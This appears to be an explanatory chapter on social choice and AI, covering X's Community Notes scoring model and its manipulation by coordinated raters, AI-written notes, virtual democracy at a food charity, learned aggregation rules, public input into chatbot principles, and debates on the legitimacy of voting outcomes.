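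The Borda bias could still affect a town that trains a small network on a few hundred past decisions. Overall accuracy is a weak test for it, because plurality and Borda agree in many elections. A better test is to use only profiles where the known rules disagree, and count how often the network follows each rule. In the 55–45 example, a network trained on plurality should elect A, so electing B would suggest the Borda bias. Retraining with twice as much data would then help show whether the bias comes from having too few examples.

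## A deployed case: Community Notes

Some posts on the social network X have a short note below them that corrects the post or adds context. Users and AI programs write the notes, other users rate them, and a fitted model determines which ones the public sees. The programme began in January 2021 as Birdwatch, when X was still Twitter, and became Community Notes in November 2022. X tells its users that a note appears if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it as helpful. Much of this requirement comes from the regulariser, and nothing in the model's formula states it directly.

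### How the model scores a note

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, published the model while they worked at Twitter. A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The model predicts each rating as

predicted rating = *g* + *a* + *n* + *v* × *w*.

Here *g* is the general level of all ratings and *a* is the rater's leniency. The note term *n* measures how helpful people find the note after accounting for the other terms. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint *v* by the note's viewpoint *w*, which raises the predicted rating if they have the same sign and lowers it if their signs differ.

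Gradient descent sets all these numbers from the ratings alone, with no data on anyone's politics, so people who rate the same notes alike end up close together on a line. Recommender systems use the same formula to predict what a particular user will like. Community Notes instead sets the viewpoint match aside and shows a note to everyone if *n* is at least 0.40.

The loss is the sum of the squared prediction errors and two penalties. Summed over all raters and notes, the penalties are 0.15 times the squares of *g*, *a* and *n*, and 0.03 times the squares of *v* and *w*. Wojcik and colleagues made the penalty on *g*, *a* and *n* five times as heavy because they worried more about showing bad notes than about missing good ones. The heavier penalty makes the fit use viewpoints to explain the ratings as far as possible before it raises a note term.

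### Ten raters who agree

Suppose ten people all give a note a 1. To simplify the arithmetic, we set the general level and everyone's leniency to zero and fix each rater's viewpoint at +1 or −1. We then fit only *n* and *w*.

If all ten raters are at +1, the model predicts *n* + *w* for each of them, and the loss is

10(1 − *n* − *w*)² + 0.15*n*² + 0.03*w*².

The sum *n* + *w* has to be close to 1, but every way of dividing it between the two terms gives the same prediction errors, so the penalties alone determine the split. At the minimum, 0.15*n* equals 0.03*w*, so *w* is five times as large as *n*, and the note term is only 0.17.

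If five raters are at +1 and five at −1, any nonzero *w* would improve the predictions for one half and worsen them for the other. The best *w* is therefore zero, and *n* rises to 0.99.

| Viewpoints of the ten raters | Penalty on *n* | Penalty on *w* | Note term *n* | Note's viewpoint *w* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten at +1 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.83 | Hidden |
| Five at +1, five at −1 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0 | Shown |
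| Nine at +1, one at −1 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.03 | Shown |
| Ten at +1 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.83 | 0.17 | Shown |

The last row swaps the two penalties but keeps the same ratings and formula, and the one-sided note now passes easily. So the ratio of the penalties is a normative commitment, even though it looks like a technical setting that guards against overfitting.

In the third row, a single rater from the other side raises the note term to 0.96, because only a high *n* can fit all ten ratings. The penalties determine how much the note term rises when support comes from only one side. When both sides have rated a note, the term depends mostly on the ratings themselves.

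The 55–45 example shows how this differs from a vote. Suppose A, B and C are three notes, the 55 people are at +1 and the 45 at −1, the general level is 0.5, and everyone rates as helpful whatever they value at 3 or more. B gets a note term of 0.50, while A and C get about zero, so only B appears. A has majority support, but its term would be about zero even with 90 supporters out of 100, because viewpoint would account for every rating. If people rate as helpful only what they value at 5 or more, all three terms are about zero and no note appears. Unlike the voting rules in earlier sections, this one can leave a post without a note, which benefits the post's author.

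### What has changed since 2022

*Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reports that the core model still used the formula, both penalties and the 0.40 threshold in late 2026. X now also requires the note's viewpoint to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note to have enough helpful ratings relative to unhelpful ones. The 2022 model covered 7,088 notes and 3,261 raters. The current one covers about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters, and X refits it every hour.

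X also runs variants of the model on ratings from countries where the programme is new and on ratings about particular topics. Community Notes' *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025), an edit to the public scoring guide, confirms that these variants use the same logic and parameters. It also introduced a rule that marks a note as unhelpful when raters on both sides mostly reject it. Since November 2025, another model, the Gaussian scorer, has been able to publish notes with fewer ratings.

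Researchers disagree about how strong the 0.15 penalty is. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, write that X's code adds up the squared errors, as in the example above, which makes the penalty equivalent to 0.15 of one extra rating of zero. Laprevotte's account of the current scaling makes it equivalent to about nine such ratings. Under that scaling, ten evenly split raters would produce a note term of 0.53, and ten raters from one side would produce about 0.14 if the viewpoint penalty grows in proportion. The verdicts in the first two rows stay the same, but the number of ratings now matters a great deal. For example, a note whose ratings are on average 0.5 higher than the other terms predict needs 36 ratings to reach 0.40.

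Laprevotte points out that the same scaling can cause a favourable rating to hide a note. Suppose a note has ten ratings that exceed the predictions from the other terms by 7.6 in total. Its note term is 7.6/18.97, or 0.401, and it appears. Now a lenient user, for whom those terms already predict 0.7, rates it as helpful. The total rises to 7.9, but the divisor rises to 19.97, so the note term falls to 0.396 and the note is hidden. This violates the requirement in May's theorem on majority rule that a result respond to changes in votes in the right direction.

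The system also selects whose ratings count. In the 2022 version, a rater's early ratings had to match the provisional verdict at least 66% of the time. Together with a check on the notes that people had written, this removed about half of the raters and ratings. The core model still favours raters with a record of spotting notes that appeal to both sides. The remaining raters have equal influence on the estimate of a note's quality once the model has accounted for ideology. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) argues that this equality slows consensus, and proposes adding a term for each rater's quality, which would make consensus faster but raters' influence less equal.

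### Effects on belief and sharing

Wojcik and colleagues tested the notes in a survey experiment in April 2022. They showed Twitter users a potentially misleading post, either alone or with a note, and asked whether they agreed with the post's main claim. Notes selected by the algorithm reduced agreement by about 26%, in a comparison of 6,046 people. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. The survey used only 46 notes, and it measured what people believed immediately after reading.

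The evidence on sharing comes from the live platform. Slaughter and colleagues (2025) found that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024) found that notes reduced spread by 62% on average and roughly doubled the odds that an author would delete a misleading post. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on Community Notes, cite both results in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, but outside researchers conducted both studies.

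A note can greatly reduce a post's later spread and still have little effect on its total spread. Laprevotte cites findings that notes have historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement had happened. If reposts follow that pattern, cutting the remaining fifth by 46% reduces the total by only about 9%. This may be why Chuai, Tian and colleagues (2024) found that the programme's staged roll-out did little to reduce overall engagement with misinformation.

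### Why most notes never appear

X published 91,670 (10.7%) of the 857,256 notes that people and programs wrote between November 2025 and August 2026. Published notes appear on average 26 hours after the post. Meta, which built its own system on the same idea, has reported publishing 6% of proposed notes.

Some notes stay hidden because they divide their raters, and others because they have too few raters. These two problems call for different remedies. To separate them, Laprevotte rebuilt the core model and looked at 529,847 hidden notes that met every condition except the 0.40 threshold. A third of them would have passed with more ratings like the ones they already had. Of those whose full rating period had ended, 44% received no ratings from eligible raters after the first day.

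Small language communities suffer most from this shortage. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model to 212.9 million public ratings and found that X published 7.8% of notes in Greek script, compared with 10.9% of all notes. When they adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek rate rose to 11.7%. Recruiting more Greek-speaking raters would therefore help more than changing the formula.

Disagreement matters too, as the differences between topics suggest. Andreou and Sirivianos sorted notes by keyword and calculated the share that X had published:

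| Topic | Share of notes published |
|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 27.2% |
| Ukraine and Russia | 12.6% |
| COVID and vaccines | 9.0% |
| Elections | 7.4% |
| Immigration | 6.7% |
| Israel and Gaza | 6.3% |

### Manipulation

A group can try to suppress a note by coordinating to rate it unhelpful. *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes*, in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, describes one case. A conspiracy account posted a false story about Jacqueline Kennedy, and a note refuting it gained "helpful" status in about three hours. The account then asked the more than 160,000 subscribers of its Telegram channel to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later the note lost its status. Nobody can prove that the appeal was the cause, but the journalists found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and one other. In simulations by Truong and colleagues (2025), summarised by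 Laprevotte, coordinated groups making up 5–20% of raters could suppress helpful notes of their choice.

Promoting a bad note is harder, because support has to come from both sides. But the formula estimates a rater's viewpoint from past ratings, so people can acquire a viewpoint on purpose by choosing how they rate. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) studies accounts that imitate agreement between opponents. In the ten-rater example, one ally who had earlier rated notes as the other side does would raise the note term from 0.17 to 0.96. As defences outside the formula, X looks for groups of accounts that rate together, predicts which verdicts are likely to flip, and holds back newly approved notes while more ratings come in.

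Making it harder to suppress notes can make it easier to force notes through. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note if its support is at least as strong as that for five notes X published earlier and the opposition to it is no stronger, with each side measured separately. The note must also still qualify after one more hostile rating. In a replay of X's data, this rule added 35,945 notes to those X had published. X sometimes asks users to rate notes at random, and 86% of their ratings of the added notes were favourable, about the same as for notes that only X's system published. With the new rule running alongside X's, one established account could suppress 5.6% of the notes it targeted, down from 24.4%, but five accounts could get 17.7% of their targets published, up from 4.0%.

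### Notes written by AI

In September 2025, X allowed an AI program to write Community Notes for the first time. By early November, eight bots were writing about a tenth of the notes, according to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025). In May 2026, Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* attributed 50.3% of all visible notes to eight AI contributors.

The largest AI writer belongs to X's own Community Notes team. Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026 it wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of published ones, while using only 22% of all ratings. The number of notes X publishes each day had risen 86% in the year since the first AI writer started. On 42% of the posts with a published note, no human had proposed one.

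Human raters still decide which notes appear, but the team has optimised its AI writer for their approval. It trained one model on what people had previously found helpful and another to predict whether a draft will pass. A third model uses early ratings, grouped by the raters' viewpoints, to delete notes that are likely to fail. This saves the raters' time, but it also discourages notes that are true but likely to divide people, so the objective affects which corrections raters see.

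A proposed note can spread false information even if it is never published. In October 2025, one wrongly stated that a video of a large protest in Boston was from 2017. X never published the note, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post that later disappeared from the site.

### Agreement across viewpoints as an objective

Rewarding agreement between opponents has advantages over counting votes. The programme's first rule required 84% of ratings to be favourable, which a large or well-organised faction could achieve alone. Under the present model, extra votes from one side add almost nothing. The present model also encourages writers to use sources and a tone that their opponents can accept. A correction endorsed by people on both sides may persuade readers who distrust professional fact-checkers. Medical researchers who examined published notes about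 COVID vaccines judged 97% of them entirely accurate, so accuracy doesn't seem to have suffered, at least on that contested topic.

That figure covers only the notes that passed, while the serious objection concerns true notes that didn't. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a claim that officials had rigged the count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The claim was based on a screenshot of the Associated Press website, taken while the site was updating its totals. The Associated Press, the state's governor and law enforcement officials all disputed it. People and AI writers both proposed notes, but none passed. ISD's *The trust consensus paradox*, an analysis of more than a year of data, finds the same tension between the features that make the system credible and its usefulness on polarising subjects.

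In such cases, a group that rejects a well-established fact can block the correction for everyone. The absence of a note may even mislead readers. Andreou and Sirivianos cite experiments in which warnings on some false headlines made those without warnings look more accurate.

The gap between topics is weaker evidence for the objection than it appears, because some of the hidden notes probably should have stayed hidden. Andreou and Sirivianos found that 71% of notes lean toward their author's own side, and a note about immigration leaves more room for opinion than one about a scam. The Los Angeles case is stronger evidence, since the facts were clear and several writers tried to write notes. It supports using agreement to choose between notes on matters of emphasis or interpretation, but agreement is a poor substitute for checking claims that public records can settle. A platform that relies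 on agreement alone will leave some plain falsehoods uncorrected.

The model also assumes that people disagree along a single dimension. Wojcik and colleagues chose one dimension in 2022 because a second barely improved predictions on their small dataset. With far more data, Andreou and Sirivianos found that a second dimension reduced the prediction error by 6%, while a third hardly helped. They interpret the first as left versus right and the second as trust in institutions. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided left from right, they found that X had published 71.5% of those that divided people least on the second dimension, but only 11.7% of those that divided them most.

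Adding the second dimension to the model would not by itself make these notes appear, because their note terms are low in both versions. X would have to decide which divisions a note must bridge. If a note had to bridge both, even fewer notes would appear. If either were enough, a note about vaccines could appear with support from left and right even if people who distrust health agencies rejected it.

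## Deciding who sets the objective

X's employees set the penalties and thresholds that determine which notes appear. Somebody makes choices like these in every system that combines preferences. In their list of open problems, An and Du ask who should choose the axioms, the loss weights and the kinds of manipulation to guard against, and how others could see and contest those choices.

### Who could decide

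Developers usually set the objective by default. They know the code, so they can spot settings that outsiders would miss, such as the sign of λ in Anil and Bao's equality target, and they can correct a mistake the same day. But the people affected can't vote the developers out, and the developers' employer may want something different from its users.

A legislature or regulator answers to voters and can force a company to comply. But its rules tend to use words such as "fair", which don't specify α or the penalty weights, so developers often end up choosing them. Officials can also misjudge what people care about. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) recount in *WeBuildAI* that software for scheduling school start times in Boston was meant to reduce racial disparities. Its designers had overlooked other things that mattered to the community, and the city never adopted it after protests.

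Experts can predict the effects of a choice. An economist, for example, can work out how much of a transfer could be lost at each value of α before the transfer stops being worthwhile. That knowledge doesn't make the economist an authority on which α is right, and when experts disagree about moral values, the selection of experts largely determines the answer.

The people affected know their own circumstances and have to live with the result. But somebody must decide who counts as affected, and those who volunteer may differ from those who don't. Participating also takes time. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that repeated consultation without tangible results can cause "participation fatigue".

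The last candidate is inference from past decisions. It suits decision-makers who can't write down a formula for what they do, but it can't separate their principles from their habits. 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh, passes surplus food from shops and canteens to charities. A fifth of the recipient organisations were getting 70% of the donations, which Lee and colleagues attribute to things like staff remembering the organisations they had served recently. A model trained to imitate those decisions would have learned to favour the same organisations.

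### Voting on the voting rule

If the people affected by a rule are to choose it and they disagree, they need a second rule to combine their views. They then need a third rule to choose the second, and so on.

Suppose the 100 people in the 55–45 example choose among three rules. Majority voting yields A and the Borda count yields B. The third rule discards every option that anyone ranks first, and so yields C. People who care only about the outcome will rank the rules as they rank the outcomes:

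| People | Ranking of the rules |
|---|---|
| 55 | Majority voting, then Borda, then the discarding rule |
| 45 | Borda, then the discarding rule, then majority voting |

If they decide by majority vote, majority voting wins 55 to 45, and if they decide by Borda count, Borda wins 145 points to 110. The discarding rule also selects itself, because it throws out the other two, each of which somebody ranks first. All three rules therefore pass the test of choosing themselves, including the discarding rule, whose result everybody likes less than B.

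Koray (2000) introduced this test in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems*. *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions* (Koray and Slinko) gives an example with 19 voters in which Borda, plurality, plurality with a runoff and a Condorcet rule elect four different options, and each rule selects itself.

We could try to narrow the field by requiring a rule to select itself for every profile and against every possible set of rivals. Borda fails this requirement. If we remove the discarding rule from the example, only Borda and majority voting are left. With two options, a Borda count is the same as a majority vote, so Borda selects majority voting over itself.

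The same reasoning applies to any rule. Each losing option could be the outcome of some rival rule, so the winning option must still win when any number of the losers drop out. Majority voting doesn't meet this requirement when preferences form a cycle, because a majority always prefers some other option to the one it picks, and therefore prefers the rule that yields that option. Koray proved that, with three or more options, dictatorships are the only rules that pass among those that treat the options alike and respect a unanimous first choice. This is because Koray's stronger test is equivalent to the Pareto condition plus independence of irrelevant alternatives, so Arrow's theorem applies.

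Koray and Slinko consider the test too strong because it compares a rule with absurd rivals that no society would use. They let a constitution exclude some rivals in advance, such as every rule that can violate the Pareto condition. If the remaining rivals are varied enough, two kinds of rule pass the test. One is dictatorship. The other selects the option that one particular person likes least among those that satisfy the Pareto condition. In the example, this is B if the person is one of the 55 and A if they are one of the 45. Koray and Slinko defend this second kind of rule as efficient and unfair to nobody, but a town seems unlikely to adopt it.

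Whoever draws up the list of permitted rules can also affect which rule wins. The discarding rule violates the Pareto condition, so this constitution would exclude it, and without it Borda no longer selects itself.

All of this assumes that people care only about outcomes. Some may also care about the rules themselves, as Koray and Slinko acknowledge. If six of the 55 think that second places should count, and vote for Borda even though A would then lose, Borda beats majority voting by 51 to 49.

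### Where the regress can stop

One reply is to choose the rule before anyone knows what it will decide. In an early version of *Choosing How to Choose*, Barberà and Jackson study how people choose the size of the majority needed to change the status quo when future proposals are still uncertain. This uncertainty makes it harder to pick a rule for the sake of one result, but it rarely removes self-interest altogether. A member of a small language community, for example, can expect to lose most votes whatever the proposals are. People can also still disagree about risk, as Harsanyi and Rawls did.

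Another reply is to require a supermajority to change the rule. If a change takes 60 votes, neither majority voting nor Borda can replace the other in the example. The group therefore keeps whichever rule it already has, which settles the argument in favour of whoever chose that rule.

In *Choosing How to Choose*, Barberà and Jackson (2004) work out when such arrangements last. In their model, a constitution contains a voting rule for ordinary business and possibly a different one for amendments. A constitution is self-stable if the society would not vote to change it under its own amendment rule.

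Suppose a society makes ordinary decisions by simple majority, and 60 of its 100 members want to require two-thirds instead. The 60 can change the rule if amendments also need only a simple majority, but not if amendments need two-thirds. Barberà and Jackson prove that every society has at least one self-stable constitution. But they call constitutions that use the same rule for ordinary decisions and amendments "dangerously simplistic", because in many societies no constitution of that kind is self-stable.

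Self-stability is a prediction that a rule will last, not evidence that it should. In the case above, 40 people keep in place a rule that 60 want to replace.

In practice, most groups stop the regress at a constitution or bylaws they already accept. Why such acceptance has force is a question for theories of legitimate authority. The regress shows that no voting rule is self-justifying, but some ways of choosing a rule may still be better than others. A town council with an accepted charter can reasonably pick the rule for a budget vote. A company that trains one chatbot for users in a hundred countries has no shared charter to rely on, which is why An and Du list the choice of a chatbot's principles as an open problem.

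### Virtual democracy at a food charity

412 Food Rescue wanted an algorithm to recommend which charity should get each donation. Choosing a nearby charity saves volunteers driving time, but donors tend to be in wealthier areas, so always choosing the nearest charity neglects poorer neighbourhoods. Lee and colleagues spent a year letting the people involved settle this trade-off. In the lecture *Social Choice and AI*, Procaccia (2026) calls the approach virtual democracy because the votes come from models of people.

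The researchers built 23 models: three of staff, six of donors, eight of recipient organisations and six of volunteers. Each participant saw 40 to 50 pairs of invented recipients, which differed in eight factors such as travel time, poverty rate and weeks since the last donation, and chose which one should get the food. Gradient descent then fitted a weight for each factor. Participants could also write their own scoring rule. Of the 15 who saw both versions, ten preferred the fitted model and five their own rule. One man chose his own rule even though it predicted 76% of his answers to new pairs, compared with 90% for the fitted model. He thought policy should follow from principles and didn't trust his case-by-case answers.

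How people were asked also affected what they said they valued. One staff member gave more weight to income and poverty when writing a rule, but more to travel time when comparing pairs, which reminded her of real deliveries. She kept the fitted model in the end. Someone offered only one of the two methods could not have noticed such a difference.

For each donation, every model ranks the eligible recipients, and a weighted Borda count combines the rankings. All but one of the participants who were asked thought influence should depend on a person's role. On average, they gave staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. The researchers divided each group's votes equally among its members, so a staff member has about 15 votes and a donor fewer than two. Differences of this size can easily decide a result. In the 55–45 example, Borda elects B only if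 each of the 45 has at least 61% of the influence of each of the 55.

The regress appears here on a small scale, because the researchers set the group weights by averaging the participants' suggestions, and an average is itself a way of combining opinions. It counted each respondent's suggestion equally, even though the resulting weights could give respondents unequal influence.

Lee and colleagues replayed 1,760 past donations to see what the algorithm would have done.

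| | Staff decisions | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (Gini index, 0 to 100) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the less-served half of recipients | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

Choosing at random among recipients that were open and could take the food would have produced a Gini index of 32. In the replay, the algorithm therefore removed most of the avoidable inequality and shortened the typical trip, but a replay can't show whether volunteers would have signed up for the new routes. In the working tool, staff see the top twelve recommendations and make the final decision.

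The participants said that being consulted made them trust the algorithm and the charity more. But one volunteer's trust in the charity fell once she saw how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food. These interviews covered only people who had helped build the system, so they provide little evidence of how anyone else would have received it.

The people who eat the food had no models of their own. Lee and colleagues explain that the charity had no contact details for them, for privacy reasons, and that most don't know how the food reaches them, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them. The researchers chose the eight factors from those that people had mentioned most often in an earlier study and for which reliable data existed. They also chose Borda, because it is simple and tolerates errors in the models. That tolerance matters because the fitted models'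 accuracy on new pairs ranged from 56% to 94%. Procaccia describes a theorem that errors in predicting people's rankings are unlikely to reverse the order of two options if their true Borda scores are far enough apart. Participants found the method fair, but three of them had trouble thinking of an alternative to compare it with.

### Inferring the objective from decisions

Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, ask whether one can recover a policymaker's welfare function from their choices. They assume that it has the form

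*M* = (sum over all people of *w* × *u*^*p*)^(1/*p*),

where *u* is a person's utility and *w* is the weight that the policymaker gives that person. With equal weights and *p* up to 1, this ranks options exactly as the family in the section on welfare objectives does, with *p* = 1 − α. Values of *p* above 1 favour people who are already well off.

If an official who weights everyone equally picks B over A in the 55–45 example, their α must be about 0.5 or more. But an official with α = 0, who adds up utilities, would also pick B if they gave each of the 45 just over 7% more weight than each of the 55. We therefore can't tell from one decision whether an official is concerned for the worst-off or favours a group, but we can from many decisions with different winners and losers. Pardeshi and colleagues prove that when the weights are known, the number of comparisons needed grows only with the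 logarithm of the number of people. When the weights are unknown, it grows slightly faster than the number of people. If a random quarter of the recorded choices are wrong, about four times as many comparisons are needed.

They tested the method on models of 18 people's preferences from the food-rescue project, but simulated the welfare judgements. They picked a value of *p* and a set of weights, generated judgements from them with random errors, and checked that the algorithm could recover both. It did so more accurately with more data and less noise, though it estimated *p* less reliably from comparisons than from numerical scores. The method has not been tested on a real official's decisions, and a real official may not follow any formula of this kind.

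Pardeshi and colleagues suggest using a learned function either to understand a decision-maker or to imitate one. Understanding is the safer use. If an official's record implies α = 0.2, someone can point out that this official would make a small transfer from a person with 10 to a person with 2 only if at least 72% of it arrived. The official can then defend the figure or decide differently, whereas an imitation would keep applying the same α.

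Fairstein, Vilenchik and Gal (2024), in *Learning Aggregation Rules in Participatory Budgeting*, drop the formula. In participatory budgeting, residents vote on which local projects to fund. Organisers who can't agree on a rule, or can't put one into words, would supply examples of votes paired with the outcomes they consider right, and a neural network would learn a rule from them.

The paper describes a hypothetical committee with two factions. One wants to maximise the total number of approvals for funded projects, and the other wants as many voters as possible to get at least one project they approved of. Suppose there is money for two projects of equal cost, 60 voters approve of a playground and a park, and the other 40 approve only of a library. The first faction would fund the playground and the park, for a total of 120 approvals. The second would fund the library and one of the other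 two, so that every voter gets a project they approved of.

For each example, Fairstein and colleagues drew a faction at random, in proportion to its size, and used its preferred outcome as the right answer. When 30% of the examples came from the first faction, the network's average results were close to those of Proportional Approval Voting, though the two could still choose different projects in a particular vote. Proportional Approval Voting is an existing rule that counts a voter's first funded project as 1, the second as ½, the third as ⅓ and so on. It would fund the library here, by 100 points to 90, but if the split were 70 to 30, it would fund the playground and the park, by 105 to 100.

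No human committee took part, and the researchers left that experiment for later. The mix of examples acts as a voting weight, so on a real committee, a member who labelled twice as many examples as a colleague would have twice the influence, perhaps without anyone noticing. The simulation avoids this problem. Fairstein and colleagues also warn that the network can't explain its choices and has no worst-case guarantees. They recommend using it to inform decisions on public budgets, rather than to make them.

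### Public input into the principles of chatbots

Anthropic trains its Claude chatbots partly on written principles, which it calls a constitution. An and Du observe that with this approach people would vote on general principles instead of pairs of answers, but that it leaves open whose principles to use and what to do when they conflict.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 American adults to help write a constitution for an AI model. Participants voted on short statements on a website called Polis and could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. About half of the ideas in the resulting document overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. A model trained on the public's version showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's, and performed about as well on tests of language and mathematics.

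The researchers favoured statements with support across groups of like-minded voters. Polis measures this support by multiplying together the share of each group that agrees, so it resembles the Nash function with groups in place of people. As with Community Notes, a statement with 90% support could fail if the other 10% formed a group of their own. Requiring support across groups may be a sensible safeguard for a chatbot's principles, but the participants didn't choose this rule.

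OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to test ways of collecting public input. In 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people in several countries to rank possible answers to sensitive questions, and compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It turned some of the disagreements into proposed changes and adopted some of those.

So far this input has been advisory. Anthropic added one principle from the 2023 exercise, about respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models. Anthropic's staff wrote its much longer January 2026 constitution, with comments from outside experts.

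| Project | What participants controlled | What the designers controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Food rescue | Their own models and the groups' voting weights | The eight factors, whom to invite, the Borda count |
| Pardeshi and colleagues | The preferences behind the 18 models | The family of functions and all the welfare judgements |
| Fairstein and colleagues | Nothing, as the committee was imaginary | The factions, the examples and the network |
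| Anthropic, 2023 | Votes on statements, and many of the statements | The question, the moderation, the selection rule, the training |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Rankings of answers, with reasons | The questions, the possible answers, which changes to adopt |

Only the food-rescue participants had a say in how much each person's view should count, and participants did not choose the final rule for combining views in any of the projects. Likewise, players in Koster and colleagues' investment game voted on mechanisms, but the researchers decided how to count the votes.

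Asking participants to make every one of these choices would exhaust most of them. Designers can find out which choices affect the results by rerunning past decisions with equal group weights, a different voting rule or one factor removed. If switching from Borda to majority voting changes one recommendation in a hundred, the designers can reasonably choose the rule themselves and publish their choice. If it changes one in three, the participants should choose, with examples of who gains and who loses under each rule.

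## Judging whether the output has authority

Suppose the 100 people in the 55–45 example live in one town, and A, B and C are plans for a vacant site. Everyone's taxes will pay for the winning plan. Majority voting and the sum of the ratings select A, while the Borda count and the Nash function select B. If the council builds A, the 45 may ask why they should pay for a plan that another defensible rule would have rejected.

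They are asking about legitimacy, the standing of a procedure to make decisions that those affected have reason to accept as binding. Most people probably think that the right to rule brings a duty to obey, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy*, but some philosophers separate the two. For David Estlund, as Enoch explains in *On Estlund's democratic authority*, a state is legitimate if the process behind its commands makes it permissible to issue and enforce them, and it has authority if its commands create duties. The council might therefore be entitled to collect the tax even if the 45 had no duty to pay it. Laufer and colleagues point out that optimisation does not in itself make a decision legitimate, so calling plan A optimal does not settle whether the council may collect the tax or whether the 45 must pay it.

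### Riker's case against the popular will

The political scientist William Riker argued in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) that no voting result can be called the people's will. In *The Debates Surrounding Social Choice*, Patty and Penn (2015) trace the argument to the fact that sensible voting systems can pick different winners from the same preferences. How often they do so depends on the electorate. The table varies the sizes of the two groups in the example but keeps their rankings and ratings the same.

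| Rule | Supporters out of 100 that A needs to win |
|---|---|
| Majority voting | 51 |
| Sum of ratings | 54 |
| Nash function | 58 |
| Borda count | 67 |
| Maximin | 100 |

If A has between 51 and 66 supporters, the first four rules disagree. If A has 67 or more, those four all choose A, and only maximin still chooses B.

Riker then supposed that everyone had agreed on one best rule. By Arrow's theorem, even that rule would either break one of the fairness conditions or sometimes produce an inconsistent ranking. In the three-person cycle from the first section, a chair could hold a majority vote between two options and then put the winner against the third. The option that enters last always wins, so the chair can choose the result.

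Voters can also misreport their preferences, as the 36 supporters of A in the first section might do to win the Borda count. Someone who sees only the ballots can't tell whether the voters were sincere. In a passage quoted on the economics site Econlib, Riker concluded that "unmanipulated outcomes are meaningless because they cannot be distinguished from manipulated ones".

Riker still defended elections because they let voters remove bad officials. He rejected "populism", the view that votes translate people's wishes into policy. Jules Coleman and John Ferejohn replied in 1986 that institutions can greatly narrow the range of possible outcomes, and that Riker gave no reason to think votes on officials are less arbitrary than votes on policies. A vote on whether to keep a mayor can't produce a cycle because it has only two options, but a vote to choose a successor can. Ingham (2013) argues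 that Riker's critique supports a republican theory of democracy rather than Riker's liberalism.

The conclusion is also too sweeping. C loses under all five rules in the table, whatever the sizes of the groups, because everyone prefers B to C. So the ballots do express a common will on that point, even though they don't settle the choice between A and B.

### Voting as evidence

Coleman, Ferejohn and Joshua Cohen proposed that voting gives evidence about the common good. *Epistemic Democracy and its Challenges* (Schwartzberg, 2015) explains that Cohen's version requires a standard of correct decisions that does not depend on the vote, such as an account of justice. Voters report their beliefs about what meets the standard, rather than what they want for themselves, and adjust those beliefs in light of what others think. Rousseau had held a similar view, that citizens who lose a vote learn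 they were mistaken about the general will.

Where voters meet Condorcet's conditions, described in the section on losses, large majorities are likely to be right. Cohen added that a political system must encourage public debate and that citizens must be motivated to vote on their judgement of the common good. Mackie (2009), in *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory*, responds that an account of this kind, even if correct, would not defeat Riker's argument, because beliefs about the best plan can form cycles just as preferences can, and two rules can still produce different results from the same ballots.

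This defence, like the statistical defence of the Bradley–Terry loss, suits a learned rule only when someone can eventually check the answers. Otherwise the training target replaces the independent standard, and a network's accuracy on that target doesn't show that the target is right. The example is such a case, because the 45 are not mistaken about B.

Tuning the rule after the vote destroys the result's value as evidence. Suppose the council asks which plan would be best for the town and finds that the Borda count favours B. It then lowers the points for second place until A wins. The result now reflects the council's opinion, which it could have announced without a vote.

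John Dryzek and Christian List argued in 2003 that discussion before a vote can lead people to agree on what the dispute is about, so that the options fall along a single line, such as from left to right. If everyone prefers options closer to their own position on that line, majority voting can't cycle. But the two groups in the example already meet this condition, with the options in the order A, B, C, and majority voting and the Borda count still give different results.

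### How often the paradoxes matter

Mackie challenges Riker's facts, arguing that cycles are absent or trivial among large electorates and that the common voting rules tend to agree when applied to real preferences. Recent counts support the claim about cycles in public elections:

- *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation* (2023) reports that 13 of 1,171 elections, or about 1.1%, had no Condorcet winner.
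- Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, found a Condorcet winner in all but two of 538 American ranked-choice elections.
- *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023) finds that these elections almost always choose the Condorcet winner. Paradoxes, such as a candidate losing because of extra support, occur in roughly 0.5–1.1% of elections where no candidate has an outright majority.

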